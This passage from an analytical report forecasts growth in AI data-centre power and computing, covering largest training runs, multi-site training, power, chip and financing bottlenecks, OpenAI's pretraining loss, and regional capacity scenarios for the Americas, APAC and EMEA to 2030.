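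| Yearly growth in power | Power after three years | Computing, if efficiency grows 1.2 times a year | Computing, if efficiency grows 1.43 times a year | Time to reach 35 times, at 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 12 times | 21 times | 35 times | 3 years |
| 2 times | 8 times | 14 times | 23 times | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 5.8 times | 9.8 times | 4.7 years |
| 1.25 times | 2 times | 3.4 times | 5.7 times | 6.2 years |
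| No growth | 1 time | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 10 years |

Current construction points to growth of about 1.5 times a year. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of projects is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. The ten-month trend would require the largest site to have about 4,200 MW by then. A bigger site could still appear in time if its construction starts soon, because Epoch AI lists projects only once construction has started and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

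Newer chips should make up part of the difference. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028 and 1,632 MW of power when complete. If both figures describe the same stage, Hyperion will do nearly twice as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. The computing record would then grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year, even if power grows much more slowly.

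Such projections have been fairly reliable over a few months. In June, Epoch AI correctly projected that Stargate Abilene would have about a million H100-equivalents by November. It also projected a million for Prometheus by October, but the site had only 770,000 in late November.

### The largest training run

Power could limit the size of the largest training run, the computing available to serve users, and the computing available for research. Training depends most on the size of a single site, because a large run needs many chips working together for months.

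The computing in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a company used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days and its chips achieved 40% of their peak 8-bit speed:

1.475 million × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = about 10²⁸ operations

Companies often divide a site among several jobs. A company short of power could also train for longer, since a run that lasts 50% longer does as much computing as one with 50% more power. But a long run can't use better algorithms that researchers find after it starts. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that faster algorithmic progress therefore favours shorter runs.

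In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. It also thought single campuses of 1–5 GW were plausible by then.

Two and a half years later, the low end of that power range has already been exceeded. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 20 times as much computing as the Colossus 2 example. If the seven-month trend continues, a single site could complete such a run by mid-2029. If power grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the date would be late 2030, close to what the study expected.

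The ten-month trend in power cannot last much longer. By the end of 2030 it would require a site of about 37 GW, more than New York State's peak demand, which Epoch AI gives as around 31 GW. Growth of 1.5 times a year would lead to about 6.5 GW, within the 4–16 GW that the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI projected in 2025 for the largest training run in 2030.

The recent pace is also fast by historical standards. According to Epoch AI, the AI supercomputer with the most power in January 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 13 MW. Growth from 13 to 1,246 MW in almost eight years means that power doubled every 14 months on average.

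### Computing for users and research

Companies can answer users' requests from many sites of different sizes, so this work is limited by total power rather than the power at any one site. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to match it.

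The capacity to serve users can grow faster than computing power. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in one year while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Demand has also grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

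Most research computing goes to experiments, which are usually much smaller than the largest training runs and can run at many sites. A company short of power has to choose whether to use its computing for experiments, training or paying customers. How soon it faces that choice depends partly on whether it can take computing from others.

For now, the leading AI developers have room to expand their computing faster than the world total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the share was probably less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

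If world capacity stopped growing, the leading companies would run out of room to increase their share much sooner. Two companies that together held 20% of the total could grow at most fivefold, which would take about 16 months if their capacity grew 3.3 times a year. A global power shortage could therefore leave the leading companies unaffected for a year or more and then slow them suddenly. OpenAI already expects somewhat slower growth. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and 12 GW at the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5 times a year, down from about three times in 2024 and 2025.

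### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 5 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW in each of five places and link the sites. Linking Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, for example, would combine about 770,000 H100-equivalents with at least 450,000 more. This eases the power limit at any one site, but the total power needed stays the same, so it doesn't help with a shortage across the whole grid.

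The simplest way to divide training among sites is to give each one a complete copy of the model and different training data. In each step, each site calculates how every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) should change. The sites then exchange results, and each site applies the average to its copy before starting the next step.

Consider two sites training a model with a trillion parameters:

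- **Data:** at two bytes per parameter, each site sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, in every step.
- **Bandwidth:** if a step takes 30 seconds and the exchange may take 3 seconds, the link must carry about 5.3 terabits per second in each direction.
- **Delay:** light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, which is trivial compared with a 30-second step.

Delay becomes a serious problem if the sites split a single copy of the model between them. Chips that share the work of one layer may need to exchange data thousands of times in each step. With 10,000 exchanges and a 10-millisecond round trip, the chips would spend 100 seconds of each step waiting. Engineers therefore keep this work inside one building or campus and send only the combined changes to the model over long distances.

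Sites can also exchange results less often. If they synchronise once every 100 steps and still spend a tenth of their time synchronising, the link needs only about 53 gigabits per second. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so training may improve the model less for the same amount of computing. Sites that work in step also have to wait for the slowest one. If one site has a flexible grid connection and cuts its power for four hours, the others may have to pause or continue without it.

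Some training is easier to spread across sites. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Many sites can generate attempts at once, because each site only needs to return its attempts and scores and occasionally receive an updated model. As developers use more computing for reinforcement learning, the size of their largest site matters less.

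The single-site record is an imperfect guide to the largest training run. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, so some listed sites may be unable to work as one machine. Some companies may also be able to train a single model across several listed sites.

### Electricity, chips or money

People who study AI growth disagree about which input is scarcest. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) argues that the bottleneck is power grids, not chips, and cites an IEA report that electricity supply is barely keeping up with AI data centres. Morales counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. In the United States, the wait for electricity is usually a bigger problem than its price.

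Europe 2031 instead expects chip manufacturing to limit the pace of growth. It forecasts about 370 GW of AI capacity by 2031, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026, with annual growth slowing from 2.2 times to 1.25 times. The main cause of the slowdown is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Europe 2031 assumes there will be about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards. Other products need some of that capacity, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into a finished chip) could reduce output further. With half of the machines' capacity, the industry could make enough AI chips for 390–430 GW.

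A third view is that companies will run short of money. Epoch AI expects the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of existing computing, spending would have to more than double every year for their computing to grow fourfold annually. Even doubling each year would raise spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output.

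Europe 2031's forecast offers a way to compare the three limits. The extra 340 GW would need the following inputs, if the sites run at 60–80% of capacity, cost $40–50 billion per gigawatt and open over five or six years:

| Input | Needed for 370 GW | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 39–44% of what the machines could make | Europe 2031 assumes up to 50% is available for AI |
| Electricity, world | 300–480 TWh more each year | Demand from all uses grew by about 800 TWh in 2025 |
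| Electricity, United States | 200–330 TWh more each year | Demand from all uses grew by about 85 TWh in 2025 |
| Money | $2.3–3.4 trillion a year | Nearly $1 trillion in 2026 |

The American row uses Europe 2031's assumption that the United States will have a bit less than 70% of world AI capacity. On these figures, US electricity supply is further than lithography from what the forecast requires. For AI alone, US electricity supply would have to grow two to four times as fast as demand from all uses grew in 2025. On the IEA's forecast, on-site gas could provide only a small part of that growth by 2030. Electricity is therefore more likely than lithography to keep the world from reaching 370 GW, unless companies build much more outside the United States.

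Over the next year or two, chips may limit AI scaling more than electricity does. Europe 2031 argues that the chip supply chain is already working at close to full capacity. If powered buildings were much scarcer than chips, buyers would be accumulating chips they couldn't install. But the neocloud CoreWeave reported that the time it needed to install new hardware fell from about three months in May 2025 to a few weeks by the end of that year. This is weak evidence, because CoreWeave is one company and buyers may order chips only once they have a building ready. Microsoft, by contrast, has faced delays in getting capacity from other companies.

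Financing looks less urgent than power for now, since Hutcheson's case study of Anthropic, listed by Epoch AI, found it unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. But slower growth in spending would slow the growth of computing much as slower growth in power would. In 2025 Redwood Research estimated that spending on training grew 2.6 times a year and computing per dollar 1.35 times, which together imply that training computing grew about 3.5 times a year. If spending grew only 1.7 times a year, the recent rate for hyperscalers' capital spending, computing would grow about 2.3 times. It would grow at the same rate if power grew 1.6 times a year and energy efficiency 1.43 times.

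The limits also affect one another. A company that expects to wait for power will order fewer chips, and lenders will offer less money for a site without a grid connection. More efficient chips ease the power limit, but they need the most advanced manufacturing.

### Power growth and AI progress

AI models improve through better algorithms as well as more computing. Researchers often combine the two into a measure called effective computing, which is the physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the computing, and its algorithms need half as much computing for the same result, its effective computing is four times as large.

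Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is an assumption for illustration because estimates vary widely. At the record sites' growth rate, effective computing would then grow by 3.3 × 3, or about ten times a year. The table shows how its pace, measured in doublings per year, would change with slower power growth:

| Yearly growth in power | Pace if algorithms keep improving at the same rate | Pace if algorithms slow in proportion to computing |
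|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| No growth | 64% | 30% |

Slowing power growth to 1.5 times a year reduces the pace of AI progress by about a fifth if improvements in algorithms don't depend on computing, and by over a third if they depend on it completely. The reduction is probably in between, because researchers need computing to test ideas but can also find better ways to use what they have.

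Algorithmic progress might depend on computing partly because some improvements work well only at large scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes earlier experiments in which new algorithms saved proportionally more computing as models grew. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would miss those extra savings. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress over periods of a few months, in which the scale of training changes little.

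Research may also slow if experiments have to wait for chips. According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, extra research labour, much of it from AI itself, has so far made progress about twice as fast without computing becoming a bottleneck. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but thinks a computing shortage could still slow research later.

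#### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's models provide a test of how closely AI progress follows power. In November 2026 the company published their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that tracking this measure is key to understanding progress, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text.

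Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 models, loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

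A shortage of power does not explain why OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, because the company's data-centre capacity grew almost tenfold over that period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training and the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

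The later acceleration may have depended on computing that OpenAI already had. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems, and then applied two years of research and unused computing all at once. If so, the jump is a one-off and is weak evidence of how fast loss will fall from now on. Electricity supplied in earlier years would also have made some of the 2026 gains possible, so a power shortage might take a year or two to affect new models.

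The measure itself is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, puts METR's range for the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how analysts fit the trend. Two broader indexes of AI capability, including METR's own, showed no matching change. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

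Loss also does not reflect all progress from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. AI progress can therefore speed up without faster growth in power, as it did before the change in OpenAI's loss.

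Reasoning models still need electricity. They generate long chains of intermediate steps, so each answer takes more computing than a direct reply. A power shortage could leave companies with capable models but too little electricity to run them for everyone who wants them.

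## Forecasting whether the regional gaps persist

By 2030 the Americas will almost certainly lead the other regions by more gigawatts than they do now. Their share of the world's live capacity will probably rise too. JLL and Knight Frank expect it to rise, but the IEA expects it to fall slightly because it projects faster growth in China than in the United States.

### Three measures of a gap

A gap between two regions can be a difference in gigawatts, a ratio, or a difference between their shares of the world total. These measures can move in opposite directions. In its Base Case, or central projection, the IEA expects IT capacity to grow from 39 GW in 2025 to 81 GW in 2030 in the United States, and from 19 GW to 49 GW in China. The gap between them changes as follows:

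- Difference: from 20 GW to 32 GW, so the gap widens.
- Ratio: from 2.1 to 1.7, so it narrows.
- Shares of the world total: from 48% and 23% to 47% and 28%, so it narrows.

The difference in gigawatts is the best measure of how much more computing one region can host than another. Regional shares are better for testing whether the split that held until 2023 is returning. A small region can gain share much more easily than it can close a gap in gigawatts. With 15 GW against the Americas' 50 GW, APAC would have to grow more than three times as fast in percentage terms just to keep the gap from widening.

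### The share rule

A region's future share depends on how fast the world grows and how much of the growth the region receives:

new share = (old share + g × f) / (1 + g)

Here g is the world's growth over the period and f is the region's share of additions. Suppose the world starts with 100 GW and grows by 50% (g = 0.5), adding 50 GW. A region that starts with 40 GW and receives 60% of the additions (f = 0.6) gains 30 GW, so it ends with 70 of 150 GW, or 47%.

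A region's share of total capacity falls only if its share of additions is below its current share of the total. According to Cushman & Wakefield, the Americas hold about 65% of capacity and received about 77% of additions in the first half of 2026. Their share of additions could therefore drop by ten percentage points and their share of the total would still rise.

Knight Frank's forecast for 2025 to 2027 has the world growing by 55%, from 60.0 to 93.1 GW:

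| Region | 2025 | 2027 | Share of additions (f) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 33.1 GW | 54.4 GW | 64.5% | 55.2% → 58.5% |
| EMEA | 12.4 GW | 18.9 GW | 19.6% | 20.6% → 20.3% |
| APAC | 14.5 GW | 19.8 GW | 15.9% | 24.2% → 21.3% |

For the Americas, the rule gives a new share of (0.552 + 0.552 × 0.645) / 1.552 = 0.585. The old share and the growth rate both happen to round to 0.552. Their lead over EMEA grows from 20.7 to 35.6 GW, and their lead over APAC from 18.5 to 34.6 GW.

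In Knight Frank's forecast, EMEA nearly keeps its share only because the Middle East grows from 1.2 to 3.2 GW, while Europe's share falls from 17.9% to 16.0%. The forecast does not allow for the Gulf war. If the Middle East opened only half of the expected new capacity, EMEA's share would drop to 19.4%.

The rule also applies to political targets. The IEA notes that the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which requires growth of 17–25% a year. Knight Frank expects world capacity to grow by 24.6% a year until 2027. If that pace lasted, the EU could meet its target and still lose share, or at best hold it.

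### Longer forecasts

JLL expects capacity to grow each year until 2030 by 17% in the Americas, 12% in APAC and 10% in EMEA. APAC would go from 32 to 57 GW, and EMEA would add 13 GW. Since JLL expects a world total of 200 GW, about 109 GW would be in the Americas.

| Forecast | Americas' share of additions | Americas' share | APAC's share | EMEA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank, 2025–2027 | 65% | 55% → 58% | 24% → 21% | 21% → 20% |
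| JLL, 2025–2030 | 61% | 49% → 55% | 31% → 28% | 20% → 17% |
| IEA Base Case, 2025–2030 | 46% | 49% → 47% | 34% → 39% | 15% → 13% |

EMEA loses share in all three forecasts. The forecasts differ on APAC, mostly because they differ on China, which receives a third of the world's new capacity in the IEA's projection. The IEA's shares do not quite add up to 100% because it counts Russia and Central Asia separately.

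Gergs and Saadi (2026), in *Forecasting Data Center Capacity Increases in the AI Era*, look further ahead than JLL and Knight Frank and expect the same direction of change. They expect North America's share to rise from 42% in 2026 to 49% in 2035, while Asia-Pacific's stays near 30%. Their study leaves out colocation companies. Its growth rates also need care, because it gives world growth as 27% a year, but its totals of 24.4 GW in 2025 and 147.1 GW in 2035 imply only 20%.

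#### The IEA's projection for China

The IEA expects data centres in China to use 137% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, compared with 90% more in the United States. The expected American increase is larger in absolute terms, at 202 TWh against 160 TWh. The IEA's 2025 outlook also projected faster growth in China, at 170% from 2024 to 2030 against 130% in the United States.

Recent growth does not fit this projection well. The IEA estimates that consumption rose 22% in the United States and 15% in China in 2025. To match the Base Case, American growth would have to slow to an average of 14% a year, while Chinese growth would have to rise to an average of 19%. The United States accounted for 59% of the world's growth in data-centre electricity use in 2025, and that share would have to fall to 44%.

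The IEA's method may explain some of the mismatch. It estimates the world's stock of servers from shipments, then divides the stock among regions using a market-research firm's regional breakdown, measures of how digital each economy is, local market revenues and project databases. The main shipment projections date from 2024, and the index of digital adoption from 2016. The results look doubtful for some small regions. The IEA puts the Middle East's IT capacity at 0.2 GW in 2025 and 0.4 GW in 2030, although Knight Frank already counts 1.2 GW there. The IEA counts the power of installed equipment and Knight Frank counts what buildings can supply, but unused space in those buildings is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

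China could still grow as fast as the IEA expects. It has plenty of electricity, and in 2025 it registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips each. But that growth would require adding about 6 GW of IT capacity a year, and Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would use only about 2.3 GW. Ordinary servers, imported chips and other Chinese chipmakers would have to account for the rest. The IEA also reports that developers have recently cancelled many projects and that senior officials, including China's president, have warned against overinvestment. The IEA's regional split is therefore weaker evidence than its world total.

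#### AI capacity to 2031

Current shares matter much less when growth is very fast. Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data-centre capacity will rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW in 2031, so g is about 11. A region that received no new capacity would keep only a twelfth of its current share. For example, Europe's share would fall from 5% to 0.4%.

In its default scenario, Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5%, or about 21 GW. China would have around 15%, the United States slightly less than 70%, and all other countries about 11%. France alone would have 37% of Europe's AI capacity, so the European figure depends heavily on a few French projects. The forecast also assumes developers build most of what they have announced. If they built only half of Europe's expected additions, and the world total stayed the same, Europe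 would have about 3%.

Europe 2031 also describes an alternative in which ambitious policy raises Europe's share to 15%. That would take about 55 GW, and most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031. Europe 2031 assumes that chip production limits the world total, so chips installed in Europe are unavailable to other regions. About nine percentage points of Europe's gain would come from the United States.

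### Sixfold or 2.6-fold growth

In May 2026, Cushman & Wakefield published figures that implied sixfold growth in the Americas and just over twofold growth in EMEA. In September, IANS reported that the same firm forecast capacity to grow only 2.6-fold in the Americas by 2030, compared with 2.7-fold in APAC and 2.3-fold in EMEA.

The May figure counts all projects at every stage. Polifke gives 43.4 GW of live capacity in the Americas, 25.3 GW under construction and 191.3 GW planned. The total is 260 GW, six times the live capacity.

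In the later forecast, Cushman & Wakefield treats the regions differently. Its APAC pipeline of 26,455 MW includes everything planned, and if all of it opened, the region's 15,135 MW of live capacity would grow by a factor of 2.7. The same calculation for the Americas in mid-2026 gives 7.4, so the forecast of 2.6 must leave out most of the American pipeline. Growing by a factor of 2.6 from 50.3 GW requires about 80 GW of new capacity, which equals everything under construction plus 15% of what developers have planned. The firm probably counted only the American projects it expects to open by 2030.

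| Region, mid-2026 | Live | Under construction | Planned | Growth if only sites under construction open | Growth if everything opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 50.3 GW | 37.7 GW | 285 GW | 1.7 times | 7.4 times |
| APAC | 15.1 GW | 4.8 GW | 21.7 GW | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| EMEA | 12.1 GW | 3.8 GW | 14.5 GW | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |

The Americas grow fastest in every forecast that applies the same rule to all three regions. APAC grows fastest only when a forecast counts all of its pipeline but just a small part of the Americas' pipeline. The figures for the Americas come from Cushman & Wakefield's update for that region, the APAC pipeline from Foo, and the EMEA figures from Cushman & Wakefield's *H1 2026 EMEA Data Centre Market Update* (2026).

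Even if capacity grew by the firm's own multiples, the gap in gigawatts would widen, because the Americas would add about 80 GW and APAC about 26 GW. The Americas' share of the world total would stay at 65%.

### How much of the pipeline will open

Only some of the planned capacity will open, so the table below shows how quickly projects have moved from one stage to the next. It uses Cushman & Wakefield's totals for the end of 2025 and mid-2026. Construction starts equal the rise in capacity under construction plus the capacity that opened.

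| Region | Under construction, end of 2025 | Opened in the next six months | Planned, end of 2025 | Construction started in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 25.3 GW | 6.9 GW (27%) | 191.3 GW | 19.3 GW (10%) |
| APAC | 3.7 GW | 1.4 GW (38%) | 15.7 GW | 2.5 GW (16%) |
| EMEA | 2.7 GW | 0.7 GW (26%) | 12.1 GW | 1.8 GW (15%) |

In six months, developers in the Americas and EMEA each finished about a quarter of the capacity they had under construction. Developers in APAC finished a larger share, perhaps because their sites are smaller. Over a full year, EMEA's live capacity rose by 1.8 GW, about 70% of the 2.6 GW that Poland Insight reports was under construction at the start. Some of the rise may come from sites that the firm had previously missed.

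These figures measure how fast projects advance, not how many projects developers eventually abandon. Most sites under construction in the Americas will probably open, because tenants have already committed to 91.7% of their capacity. Planned projects are much less certain, especially in the Americas, where builders started work on a tenth of planned capacity in six months, compared with about a sixth in the other regions. Some of those starts may be projects that entered the pipeline after December.

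Planned capacity is growing much faster than developers can build it. In the Americas it rose by 94 GW in the first half of 2026, nearly 14 times the capacity that opened. APAC's whole pipeline grew from 16.6 GW in mid-2025 (Caillavet, 2025, *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand*) to 26.5 GW a year later. According to DC Byte, 84% of all data-centre capacity in Finland is still at the early stage. Cushman & Wakefield finds that the part of EMEA's pipeline that can realistically be delivered is shrinking, even as the pipeline grows.

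Discounting every region's unbuilt capacity by the same percentage does not raise the other regions' shares much, because the Americas have 81% of the capacity under construction and 89% of the planned capacity. If developers finished everything under construction and nothing else, the Americas' share would rise from 65% to 71%, while APAC would have 16% and EMEA 13%.

The Americas would lose share only if their planned projects were completed at a much lower rate than those elsewhere. If APAC and EMEA built their entire pipelines, a total of 44.8 GW, the Americas would need about 83 GW to keep a 65% share, which is everything under construction plus 16% of planned capacity. If APAC and EMEA opened only half of their planned capacity, the Americas could hold their share by opening 4% of theirs.

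### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate growth, especially in the United States. Knight Frank's *Global data centre market is projected to reach US$4 trillion by 2030* (2025) forecast that the world's capacity would rise 46% over two years. Data Centre Solutions' *Global data centre market set for 'unprecedented' growth* gives the increase as 20,828 MW by 2027, which implies growth from about 45 to 66 GW. Knight Frank now puts the total at 60 GW in 2025 and expects it to pass 66 GW during 2026 and reach 93 GW in 2027.

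The old forecast for 2027 therefore looks about 27 GW too low. Up to 5 GW of that may come from a change in the starting figure, since Knight Frank later put 2024 capacity at 50.3 GW. The rest comes from comparing two forecasts, so it will remain uncertain until 2027 is over.

Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific on track to overtake United States* (2025) made the bolder prediction that Asia-Pacific would pass the United States in colocation capacity before 2030. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Asia Pacific set to overtake US in data centre capacity by 2030*, the firm forecast 23.9 GW of colocation in Asia-Pacific in 2030 and 18.3 GW in the United States.

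The American half of that forecast already looks far too low. JLL counts 66 GW under construction in North America. Companies are building 28 GW of that for themselves, and the other 38 GW is mostly for tenants. That 38 GW is about twice the 18.3 GW of colocation capacity that Cushman & Wakefield expected the United States to have in 2030. Some of it is in Canada, and some is in single-tenant buildings, which Cushman & Wakefield may not count as colocation, but even half of it would exceed the forecast. In Asia-Pacific, live capacity of all kinds plus everything under construction comes to only 19.9 GW.

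JLL's outlook may be too low as well. It implies that the Americas will add about 59 GW between 2025 and 2030, less than JLL already counts under construction in North America. Tenants who sign leases today expect to move in during 2028, so much of that capacity should open well before 2030.

The IEA has done better at forecasting the world total. Global data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projections (IEA). But this covers only one year and does not test the projected split between regions.

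Not every forecast has moved up. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected 435 GW of AI capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 drew on that work but forecasts only 370 GW by 2031, because of limits on chip manufacturing.

#### Knight Frank's forecast for 2026

Knight Frank's latest forecast was that the Americas would add 8.6 GW in 2026, EMEA 2.8 GW and APAC 2.2 GW. In the first six months, Cushman & Wakefield counted additions equal to 80% of the year's forecast in the Americas, 63% in APAC and 25% in EMEA. The comparison is rough because the firms count different buildings, but it suggests that Knight Frank underestimated the Americas' share of new capacity. If the Americas kept receiving 77% of additions until the end of 2027, as they did in those six months, instead of the forecast 64.5%, their share of total capacity on Knight Frank's count would reach 63%, not 58.5%.

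Knight Frank's later city figures suggest the same about Europe. The firm expected London, Frankfurt, Dublin, Paris, Milan and Madrid to add 795 MW in 2026, but by mid-year they had added only 177 MW. Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Melbourne had together passed their full-year forecast, though corrections to the data probably explain some of the rise. Riyadh had 90 MW against a year-end forecast of 293 MW.

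### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below start from Cushman & Wakefield's totals for mid-2026 and assume that all capacity now under construction opens by the end of 2030. They differ in how much of the planned capacity also opens by then. Unannounced projects could open in that time too, but many announced ones will fail, so today's pipeline is a reasonable guide to the total.

| | Mid-2026 | Concentration | Stable shares | Rebalancing |
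|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity that opens, Americas | – | 20% | 15% | None |
| Planned capacity that opens, APAC and EMEA | – | 50% | All | All |
| World total | 77.5 GW | 199 GW | 203 GW | 160 GW |
| Americas | 50.3 GW (65%) | 145 GW (73%) | 131 GW (64%) | 88 GW (55%) |
| APAC | 15.1 GW (20%) | 31 GW (15%) | 42 GW (21%) | 42 GW (26%) |
| EMEA | 12.1 GW (16%) | 23 GW (12%) | 30 GW (15%) | 30 GW (19%) |
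| Americas minus APAC | 35 GW | 114 GW | 89 GW | 46 GW |
| Americas ÷ APAC | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The gap in gigawatts widens in all three scenarios, even in Rebalancing, where the Americas' share falls by ten percentage points. The forecast for gigawatts is therefore much safer than the forecast for shares.

The world totals in the Concentration and Stable shares scenarios may be too high. Each adds more than 120 GW in four and a half years, while the IEA's highest case adds 103 GW of IT equipment in five years. A shortage of memory chips could also slow growth in every region until late 2027. A worldwide shortfall would not change the regional shares much. If every region added a quarter less than in Concentration, the Americas would still have 72%.

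Cushman & Wakefield may also miss many Chinese data centres, since JLL and the IEA estimate about twice as much capacity for APAC. Suppose that APAC has another 15 GW and that it grows as fast as the IEA expects China to. The Americas would then have 54% of the world total today. By 2030, their share would still rise in the Concentration scenario (to 61%), stay the same in Stable shares and fall in Rebalancing (to 44%).

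#### What would favour each scenario

Each scenario requires a different pace of building. The averages below cover the nine half-years from mid-2026 to the end of 2030:

| Capacity opened per half-year | Americas | APAC | EMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, actual | 6.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 0.7 GW |
| Concentration | 10.5 GW | 1.7 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Stable shares | 8.9 GW | 2.9 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Rebalancing | 4.2 GW | 2.9 GW | 2.0 GW |

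Concentration is the most likely of the three scenarios because it requires the smallest change from what developers are already doing. Developers in the Americas would have to start building another 57 GW early enough to open it by 2030. At the pace of early 2026, they would start that much in a year and a half. The capacity opened there per half-year had already risen from 3.9 GW in the second half of 2025 (Cushman & Wakefield) to 6.9 GW in the first half of 2026. This scenario would become more likely if construction starts in the Americas stayed near 19 GW per half-year and tenants kept committing to about 90% of the space in advance.

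Stable shares would depend more on the other regions. APAC would have to open capacity twice as fast as in early 2026, and EMEA nearly three times as fast. Signs of this would include APAC opening at least 2 GW per half-year in 2027 and European developers starting work on sites that are now only planned. In EMEA, the five old hubs hold 43% of live capacity but only 32% of the pipeline, down from 39% six months earlier (Cushman & Wakefield), so newer markets such as Helsinki, Madrid and Abu Dhabi would have to provide most of the acceleration. In the Gulf, new construction after the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus would be better evidence of acceleration than the opening of buildings that Khazna started before the war.

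Rebalancing would require a slump in the United States while other regions kept accelerating. The Americas would open only what is under construction now, at little more than the pace of late 2025. Local opposition could contribute to the slump. Only 14% of Americans support data-centre development in their own community, according to JLL, but so far opposition has mainly moved projects elsewhere in the country. A financial shock could stop construction faster, but it would probably slow building in Europe and Asia too, because the same American companies pay for many data centres there. The most plausible route to Rebalancing is therefore that China makes far more AI chips or imports them in large numbers, while American developers run short of power or credit.

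A change of direction will show up in capacity under construction before it shows up in live capacity, because most of the sites that open in 2027 are already under construction. If the amount under construction in the Americas fell below 37.7 GW while the amounts in APAC and EMEA kept rising, Rebalancing would become more likely, even if the Americas were still opening record amounts of capacity.
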